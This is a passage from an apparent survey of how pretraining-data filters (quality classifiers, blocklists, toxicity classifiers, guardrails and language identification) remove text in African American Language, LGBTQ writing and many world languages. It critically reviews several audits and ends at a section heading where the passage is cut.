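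Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had found in C4. They saw features of African American Language in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. An educational filter would rightly remove such lists, so some of the 30-fold drop probably comes from removing spam rather than dialect. The classifier may also miss real African American Language, because it was trained on tweets, which are often written differently from web pages.

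Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language is underrepresented in every corpus compared with American demographics. That seems likely for the corpora where its share is so small, but the size of the gap is unknown because the corpora contain English from many countries, not all African Americans use the dialect, and those who do may write in another variety online. A better comparison would be with the dialect's share of public web writing, which the audit does not estimate.

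Even the confirmed texts may teach a model a distorted version of the dialect. The annotators saw its features in some C4 texts but thought 51% of those were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written. Others came from companies that used the dialect in advertising, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." A curator who increased the share of text detected as the dialect could therefore end up adding more advertisements.

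Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the documents detected in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues treat this as a low estimate because altered spellings hide some matches, but runs of this length can also match by coincidence. Hip-hop matters to Black culture, but people don't write like rap lyrics when they ask for medical advice, and the training data doesn't label these lines as lyrics.

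The annotators also judged about 25% of the C4 texts to reinforce stereotypes and 29% to be inappropriate for a language model to produce. These percentages are weak evidence because agreement among the annotators was low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for appropriateness, compared with 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written the text. Deas and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers of the dialect in building models. It also means that a curator couldn't treat one speaker's judgments as the community's view.

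To test the filters, Deas and colleagues took texts from RedPajama-v2 that their classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language. They compared these with an equal number that the classifier assigned to White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. They ran 16 filters on the texts and put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each filter's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A higher score meant the filter was more likely to keep the text.

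| Type of filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Language identification | Favoured White Mainstream English |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | Favoured White Mainstream English |
| Two classifiers that use Wikipedia alone as good text | Did not favour White Mainstream English |
| Twelve other quality filters, including those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline | All but one favoured White Mainstream English |

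The results for the two Wikipedia classifiers are surprising because critics often name Wikipedia as the source of the bias. The toxicity result agrees with earlier research in which annotators and classifiers rated African American Language as more toxic. One possible cause is that toxicity classifiers have learned to associate the dialect's grammar with insults, and another is that they are reacting to swearing in song lyrics.

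The comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the two samples. In C4, annotators confirmed that only about 30% of the texts in the same confidence range were African American Language. If that also holds for RedPajama-v2, most of the texts in its African American Language sample were something else, such as lists of rappers. The texts in that sample were also about a third shorter on average, and both of the other audits found that short texts tend to score worse. The results are differences in average score, so they don't show how many documents a curator would lose at a real cutoff.

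A second experiment used more reliable examples of the dialect: 11,787 passages from recorded conversations, 50,000 tweets and 10,000 hip-hop and rap songs. Most of the 16 filters favored natural speech over lyrics. Eleven scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the songs. But transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare online, so curators have few to keep. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The experiment had no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it doesn't show how the dialect itself affects scores.

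Pairs of texts with the same meaning but different dialects could show whether quality filters favor standard English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used two collections of such pairs to study language models. One has tweets in African American Language alongside versions that people rewrote in standard English. In the other, software turned standard English into five dialects, including Appalachian and Indian English. A program that compares meanings gave the pairs of tweets an average similarity of 0.92 and the software-made pairs more than 0.98, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yang did not test quality filters, but a researcher could run the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same pairs with little computing power. Any consistent difference in score would come from the wording rather than the subject. The tweets would be the better test, since the software's rules may exaggerate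 a dialect or miss much of it.

### Which results apply to current filters

The three audits tested some filters that curators have largely replaced and others that they still use.

| Filter | Tested on | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with GPT-3's design | School newspapers, self-described websites, African American Language | GPT-3; a similar one for Google's PaLM |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Self-described websites, African American Language | CCNet |
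| Gopher's rules | Self-described websites | FineWeb, Olmo 3 |
| fastText language identification | Self-described websites, African American Language | FineWeb, Beam |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | African American Language | FineWeb-Edu, OPEN-1B |
| DCLM classifier | African American Language | DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC, GneissWeb |

The most careful results on place and occupation concern the older classifiers. None of these audits tested whether the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier favours urban schools or prestigious jobs, though this would be easy to test because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset and both classifiers are public. Wettig and colleagues found that most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects, so it may well have stronger topic preferences than GPT-3's filter did. Less of the DCLM classifier's benefit comes from that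 mix, so it is harder to predict whose pages it would remove.

The finding about English pages from Asia is the most likely to apply now. Gohari and colleagues note that FineWeb relies on fastText, and FineWeb's cutoff is stricter than the 0.5 that every page in *AboutMe* had already passed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model's training data, also lists a fastText program for identifying languages. A curator could reduce the losses by checking each paragraph separately and keeping the English ones, though that would still discard the non-English text on bilingual pages.

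Curators have started to address the preference for certain topics, mainly to protect technical text. Beam's developers calculated that rules like Gopher's would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in their web pages on science, code and mathematics, so they designed separate filters for each domain. Ettinger and colleagues sampled within topics for Olmo 3, so an article about food no longer has to outscore one about a presidential election. The fisherman's page would be ranked against other pages on its own topic, but it would still rank below a page that gives the same advice in standard English if the classifier marks down Newfoundland English.

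## What do filters for harmful content remove?

Filters for harmful content target toxic, hateful or sexual text. They mostly rely on words that also appear in harmless writing, so they can remove a well-written page because it quotes an insult or discusses sexual health.

### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

A blocklist matches words regardless of their meaning, and under C4's rule a single match removes the whole page. The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote C4's list for a different purpose. Its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and tested each word by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The word "sex" may fail that test as a search suggestion, but it is an ordinary word on a page about contraception.

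Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched for the list's words in Common Crawl sentences that name a person. The most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and some of the "dick" matches were probably people named Dick. If the Newfoundland fisherman's page thanks a brother named Dick, C4's rule deletes the whole page, including what it says about ice. A second list, adapted from the hate-speech lexicon Hatebase, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so filtering with it could remove a wedding announcement or a history of slavery.

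A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is widely used. The DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives Perspective's definition of toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the text is toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it is not necessarily nastier. The curator chooses the score above which texts are removed.

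In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Switching to another classifier can change what a curator removes. In their sample, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while the classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649.

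*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why classifiers mistake harmless text for abuse. First, people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American Language and misjudge it as toxic. Second, many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

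Reclaimed words are even harder to classify. They began as insults, but some members of the insulted group now use them for themselves. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of queer slang, gives the example "I love hanging out at my local dyke bar!" It cites an earlier test of a classifier called Detoxify on sentences containing slurs. Detoxify's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.59 when the writer was outside the group the slur refers to and 0.25 when the writer belonged to it.

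Veloso and colleagues also tested classifiers on 790 sentences, half of them harmful. Dolma's classifier caught 29% of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The classifier with the best overall score caught 80% of the harmful sentences but wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Switching to it would remove much more abuse, but also about five times as much harmless slang.

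### What C4's blocklist removed

Bender and colleagues had predicted that C4's blocklist would remove writing from LGBTQ communities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested the blocklist's effects by building a version of C4 without it. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents, cutting the corpus from 395 million to 365 million. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and the rejected pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, so the blocklist removed 21% of the tokens.

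Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the rejected pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

The researchers then checked which identity terms were most strongly associated with removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had a stronger association than racial and ethnic terms. This measure doesn't show what share of pages about gay people the blocklist removed. The researchers also read a sample of 50 rejected pages, and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. The sample is too small for precise figures, but it suggests that the blocklist often removed what its users intended, along with a substantial amount of harmless text.

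The differences between dialects were large:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

These labels came from a model trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues found that a similar classifier often mislabels lists of rappers' names as African American Language, so the 42% probably includes lyrics and spam as well as ordinary writing. The blocklist also doesn't account for most of the dialect's scarcity. Documents labelled as African American English made up 0.07% of C4, and restoring the removed 42% would raise that to only about 0.11%.

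Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. Some later developers, including those behind Dolma and Alibaba's Qwen models, turned to classifiers. In the 2026 version of *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none of the filtering strategies the researchers were looking for.

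To measure removal rates directly, they also took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl, linked the names in them to a database of people, and ran seven filters on the sentences or documents. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters removed. The study uses "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

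| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

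Shutterstock's list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed few of either. The quality filters removed far more text, and more of it was about men. Pornography explains at least part of the gap between women and men on the harm filters, since in the 2025 version "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in flagged sentences. These figures cover only people in the database, most of whom are well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

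### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied a wider set of identities. They split 102,727 documents from the same crawl into sentences and ran four filters on the sentences: Shutterstock's list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from an academic safety benchmark.

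The researchers say they compared identities using the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each system flagged. It omits HateBERT, which flagged at most 0.4% of the mentions of any of these groups.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
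| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures are more mixed. The Hatebase list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

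The comparison also included only sentences that a filter had flagged, so the Shutterstock column mostly shows how often that list was among the filters that flagged them, not how much of the web's text it would remove. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about cisgender people and 10,000 about transgender people, and the four filters together flag 500 of the cisgender sentences and 100 of the transgender ones. At the rates in the table, Shutterstock's list would flag about 243 cisgender sentences (2.4%) and 77 transgender ones (0.8%). Transgender people would lose less text, despite the higher percentage in the table. The true numbers could just as well show the opposite, but the study doesn't report them.

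Another problem is that the set seems to include sentences that none of the four filters flagged. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences seem to have passed all four filters. The paper doesn't explain why. Leaving such sentences out would shrink the gaps between groups. If no two filters flagged the same sentence, Shutterstock's rate would become about 62% for men and 66% for women, and about 63% for cisgender people and 76% for transgender people.

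The study doesn't separate identity from subject matter either. A sentence from a pornographic site and one from a medical guide both count as transgender mentions, and the researchers don't report how many came from each kind of page. They could test whether the word "transgender" itself raises the risk by swapping it for "cisgender" in otherwise identical sentences and running the guardrails again.

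The result for Central Americans is the most extreme and the hardest to trust. Stranisci and colleagues analysed only regions with at least 50 sentences, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number for Central America. Hatebase's rate of 0.2% implies at least about 400 sentences. These could come from a few sites or from many copies of one page, and the appendix reports no check for repetition. A single advertisement containing a country's name and a word on Shutterstock's list would produce much the same pattern if it were copied hundreds of times. The study's confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so copies would make the result look more certain than it is.

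Two linguistics undergraduates, interns on the project, then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong in general. The students agreed on 85% of the decisions, but because both wanted to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46. Their decisions show that reasonable readers can often disagree with the software, but a larger and more varied panel might keep much less.

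### When keeping and removing both do harm

The students could also say what harm might follow from keeping a sentence and from removing it. The researchers grouped their answers:

| Subject | Harm if kept | Sentences | Harm if removed | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Reduces a group's representation | 37 |
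| Politics | Spreads slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hate and discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

Similar sentences about sex work received opposite decisions. An advertisement for webcam performers was marked for removal, and one student said it objectified sex workers. An advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad was marked for keeping because some sex workers could feel unrepresented without it. All three guardrails flagged both advertisements, and none of the filters did. A third advertisement, also from an escort, counted as racial objectification, although the sentence quoted in the paper doesn't mention race.

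Other cases are clearer. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin to reveal the blood clots, but a student wanted to keep it for people with warts. The systems also flagged a line of music history about a Black woman who sang about sexual gratification in the early 1970s, and the students would have kept that too. No filter caught an advertisement for cannabis sweets, though the students had good reason to object to it.

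The guardrails also flagged political opinion, such as an anti-immigration claim that the Democratic Party is letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" under the guise of asylum to gain voters. All three guardrails classified the claim as unsafe, though no filter flagged it. A student objected that removing it would mean losing some political points of view. But keeping it would leave in an accusation about the party's motives that is presented as fact. The study doesn't break down the 54 political sentences by party or position, so we can't tell from this example whether guardrails treat one side more harshly.

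### The case for harm filters

Harm filters do make models less abusive. Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and compared it with models trained on versions that left out pages above a chosen Perspective toxicity score. They gave each model harmless openings and had it continue each one 25 times. The chance that Perspective would rate at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic was 44% for the unfiltered model, 28% with the mildest filter, which kept 85% of the documents, and 17% with the strictest, which kept 22%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from removing the 15% of documents with the highest scores. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

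The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. But the filter also made the model's continuations of tweets in African American English less toxic. Human raters' average toxicity score for them fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop at least as large as for the other tweets.

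Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering the model away from toxic words as it wrote. One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest settings of another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also found that, under all four methods, the model strayed from the topic more when the opening was in African American English. These methods act on a finished model, so the figures don't measure the effects of a pretraining filter, though both approaches depend on the same kind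 of labelled comments.

Filtering can reduce a model's prejudice as well as its rudeness. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small models, removed the 3.4% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful. Measured bias fell significantly and performance dropped slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the drop in bias did not come only from having less text.

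For some groups, harm filters may also do less damage than quality filters. Veloso and colleagues measured how well a model trained on Dolma predicted slang terms, and how Dolma's own filters scored sentences containing those terms. The model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences had low quality scores, but its performance was not significantly related to toxicity scores. This is a correlation from one model, and rare slang could be hard to predict for other reasons.

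Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because much abuse is written well enough to pass. Stranisci and Hardmeier's quality filter trained on OpenWebText removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of the sentences the harm filters had flagged, and the one trained on Wikipedia kept at least 90%.

Child safety is another reason to filter, especially for models that children may use. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes flagging adult pages in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus, with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses. The list comes from a collection that schools use to control internet access. An address list doesn't reject a health page for using the word "sex", but it can include whole social networks where only some users post adult material. Filtering out those networks would also remove harmless posts.

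Some developers filter out dangerous knowledge instead of offensive language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, to make it harder for people who later tampered with a model to bring out dangerous abilities. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the same work, points out that developers who report filtering for safety don't describe their methods or how much text they remove.

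Curators also have legal duties. Many countries ban child sexual abuse material, and privacy and copyright laws can restrict the use of other text. The four filters in the 2026 audit do little to help with privacy or copyright, because none of them looks for either problem. Among sentences that all four had passed, Llama Guard marked some as unsafe, 35% of them for intellectual property and 34% for privacy, though nobody checked whether those verdicts were right. A curator worried about the law would need different software, and could meet many of these duties without deleting pages just for containing the word "sex".

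## Which languages and regions are missing, and at what stage are they lost?

A page in Nepali or Swahili can drop out of a training corpus long before it reaches a quality filter or blocklist. A crawler may never find the page, or software may mistake its language for another. Many people also never write online in the language they speak at home. Curators control only some of these stages, so it matters how much of the gap between languages exists before the text reaches them.

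### Shares of speakers and shares of pages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, lists each language's number of speakers and share of Common Crawl. The table's first column divides those speaker numbers by a world population of 8.2 billion. *FineWeb2* leaves out English, so the third column also removes English from Common Crawl. The last column divides each language's document count in FineWeb2 by the dataset's total of about 5 billion.

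| Language | Share of people who speak it | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of its non-English pages | Share of FineWeb2 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 41% | – | – |
| German | 1.6% | 6.0% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Chinese | 13% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 13% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Indonesian | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 0.65% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
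| Nepali | 0.4% | 0.053% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Tagalog (Filipino) | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

German's share of Common Crawl is nearly four times its share of speakers. Arabic's share of Common Crawl is about a seventh of its share of speakers, and Tagalog's is about a hundredth. These comparisons are rough because the speaker counts include second-language speakers, and many people write in a different language from the one they speak most.

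Common Crawl's page shares are also limited, because they cover only HTML pages and count only the main language of each page. The language-detection program recognises only 160 languages, so any other language has no share, however many pages use it.

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web addresses. It finds that languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. It puts English at nearly half of all addresses, close to the 49.7% of websites that the web survey service W3Techs (2026) counted as English in June, but higher than the English share of Common Crawl's pages.

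Document counts in FineWeb2 fit the World Bank's pattern. The corpus has 22.1 million documents in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, and 30.0 million in Slovak, which has about five million speakers. It has 1.2 million in Swahili and 3.0 million in Icelandic, which has about 400,000 speakers. But national income can't be the whole explanation. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian had 0.70% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl and Arabic had 0.65%. Arabic has far more speakers, and several Arabic-speaking countries are rich. The paper argues that Persian isn't simply short of digital text.

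### Text that people never wrote or never put online

The Newfoundland fisherman might have learned about spring ice from an Inuit hunter in Labrador. The hunter would have taught the lesson aloud in Inuttitut, the local Inuit language, so a web crawler could not find it.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the amount of text and labelled data available. Nearly nine in ten fell into the lowest class, with practically no data. Five years later, *FineWeb2* covered 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 had at least 10,000 documents, and 642 had 100 or fewer. There are more than 7,000 languages, so most don't appear in FineWeb2 at all.

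Some languages have many speakers but little text because people write in another language or variety. Burkert and colleagues describe the Philippine internet as mostly English, which helps explain why Tagalog has so few pages for about 80 million speakers. Arabic speakers often write in Standard Arabic, which differs from what they speak at home. FineWeb2 has 62.0 million documents in Standard Arabic, 2.4 million in Moroccan Arabic and 0.9 million in Egyptian Arabic. Egypt has about three times as many people as Morocco, yet Egyptian Arabic has fewer documents, so software errors may have affected the dialect counts.

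Cost also keeps people offline. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's budget in low-income countries. In 2023, fewer than 5% of people there used basic digital services such as email and web search.

Some people are online but can't do much there in their own language. The Coalition on Digital Impact surveyed organisations that work with underserved language communities, and only about 29% said those communities could navigate the internet in their native language. *AI Is Raising the Stakes for Language Inclusion on the Internet*, a CircleID article by the coalition's director, adds that local-language text is often found mainly in news and social media. Facebook largely blocks Common Crawl, so people can write a great deal there without adding much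 to the archive.

### Pages the crawler misses

For larger languages, the share of pages in Common Crawl roughly matches the share of websites. Arabic has 0.6% of the websites W3Techs surveyed and 0.65% of the crawled pages, and German has about 6% of both. The crawler doesn't seem to add to English's lead on the wider web, although Common Crawl says its data has "always been biased towards English content". The comparison isn't conclusive, because W3Techs concentrates on popular sites and could miss many of the same small sites as the crawler.

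Small languages have much patchier coverage. *Infini-News* (2026), which counts articles in Common Crawl's separate news collection, found that five low-resource languages had between 10,000 and a million times fewer articles per month than the five largest languages. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a small language, or none.

These gaps could mean that few publishers exist or that the crawler doesn't know about them. The starting list of sites matters, because the levels of the large languages stabilized only after Common Crawl expanded that list in 2017. Volunteers had helped add over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English for its main archive by September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

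### Text under the wrong label

When software sorts web pages by language, a small error rate on a large language can ruin the corpus of a small one. Suppose a crawl has a million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a closely related small one. If the software labels every page in the small language correctly but mistakes 0.5% of the others for it, the small language's corpus will contain 1,000 pages in that language and 5,000 in the large one. About 83% of its pages will be in the wrong language, even though the software labeled more than 99% of the crawl correctly.

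In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) audited 205 single-language corpora from five public collections. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were of acceptable quality. A dataset could therefore list languages that it didn't really cover.

Newer corpora use software that recognises more languages. The software used for FineWeb covers 176, compared with 193 for the second version of HPLT (a European project's multilingual corpus) and 1,880 for *FineWeb2*. But covering more languages doesn't solve the imbalance between large and small ones. When a small language has a large relative, over 90% of the documents labelled as the small language can still be in another language.

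To find documents labeled with the wrong language, Hugging Face compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. The company removed such documents from those languages unless the web address suggested the label was right. A manual check of three languages found that this improved precision, the share of kept documents with the right label, by almost 30% for some of them.

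Some of FineWeb2's document counts still look suspicious. The dataset has more documents in Latin than in Swahili. It also has 21.2 million documents in Bosnian but only 6.2 million in Croatian, although Croatia has more people than Bosnia. The two languages are very similar, so the software may have labelled many Croatian pages as Bosnian. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to link documents to countries. It linked only 3.0 million Bosnian-language documents to Bosnia, though many documents had no usable clue in their address.

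The best confidence cutoff also varies by language. Two older corpora each used one cutoff for every language, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. When Hugging Face trained models on text selected with different cutoffs, the models did best with cutoffs above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian and around 0.3 for Swahili. Even that low cutoff removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili, and mC4's cutoff of 0.7 would have removed more.

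FineWeb2 uses this formula for each language:

cutoff = median score − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.85. With a median of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives 0.20, so the minimum cutoff of 0.3 applies instead.

Pages that mix English with another language can be left out of both FineWeb and FineWeb2. FineWeb2 starts with the pages that scored below FineWeb's English cutoff of 0.65, then removes those its own software classifies as mainly English. For example, if a page in English and Inuttitut had an English score of 0.6 and FineWeb2 still classified it as English, both corpora would probably leave it out.

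Standard tests can hide such errors because they often include similar amounts of text in each language, unlike the web. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested existing language identification programs on web text. Its benchmark covers 109 languages, and volunteers labelled more than 350,000 lines for it, according to Common Crawl.

### Filters tuned on English

Other languages need different limits in the counting rules, as well as their own lists of common words. Chinese words, for example, have fewer characters than English words, and German words have more. Thai is written without spaces between words, so software has to separate them before it can count them.

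For *FineWeb2*, Hugging Face compared five ways of setting the limits by training 207 small models in nine languages. One method left the English limits unchanged. Another set each language's limit to remove the same share of reference text as the English limit removed in English. The company tested three groups of rules, and keeping the English limits wasn't the best choice for any of them.

With the adapted rules, the average benchmark score rose from 19.3 to 20.7 for Turkish and from 20.9 to 22.5 for Chinese. These gains are relative to unfiltered text, so they don't show how much good Turkish or Chinese text the English limits would have removed. Hugging Face acknowledges that its tests don't measure how well a model fits a culture.

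No single method did best in every language. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but HPLT did better in Indonesian (22.4 against 20.3). Some single-language corpora, often tuned by native speakers, also beat FineWeb2's automatic method.

### Pages that inflate coverage

A language can have thousands of documents in a dataset but very little variety among them. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. For many languages, the Bible was also the only clean text available to train the software that identifies languages, so the software may recognise Bible-like text best.

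Translated websites also make languages look better covered than they are. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. At that rate, 100 websites would have 160 language versions, 85 on the single-language sites and 75 on the 15 multilingual ones. If one version on each multilingual site is the original, the other 60 (38% of the total) are translations. These may be useful, but many add little local knowledge.

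The estimate doesn't separate human translation from machine translation. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 combinations of language and region in which every document came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm. That is only 1.4% of the 5,954 combinations they analysed in detail, but in 34% of the combinations, one website supplied more than half the documents.

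### How much of the gap predates curation

One way to estimate where languages are lost is to compare the amount of text per speaker at successive stages. The table shows the ratio of German's text per speaker to that of each of four other languages. For example, German accounts for 6.0% of websites and has 135 million speakers, while Arabic accounts for 0.6% and has 370 million, so German has about 27 times as many websites per speaker.

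| Compared with | Websites | Common Crawl pages | FineWeb2 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Indonesian | – | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Arabic | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Nepali | – | 27 | 24 |

For these languages, almost all of the gap with German existed before Hugging Face processed the text. The small declines in the last column may not mean much, because the sources cover different years and use different language-identification software. But nothing here suggests that the FineWeb2 pipeline widened the gap.

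This estimate applies only to fairly large languages and to a corpus built to include them. For very small languages, language identification errors make the counts too unreliable to compare. Curators can also exclude languages completely. FineWeb's English cutoff excluded about 60% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl, and a developer who trains on FineWeb alone uses none of them.

Many developers probably do choose English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English datasets make up 57.4% of dataset volume on Hugging Face, while English pages make up 42.1% of Common Crawl. Spanish and Arabic datasets make up 0.2% each, though the real shares of these languages are higher because multilingual datasets account for another 35%. Still, choosing which languages to include can remove far more non-English text than a badly adjusted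 filter.

### Regions and cultural topics

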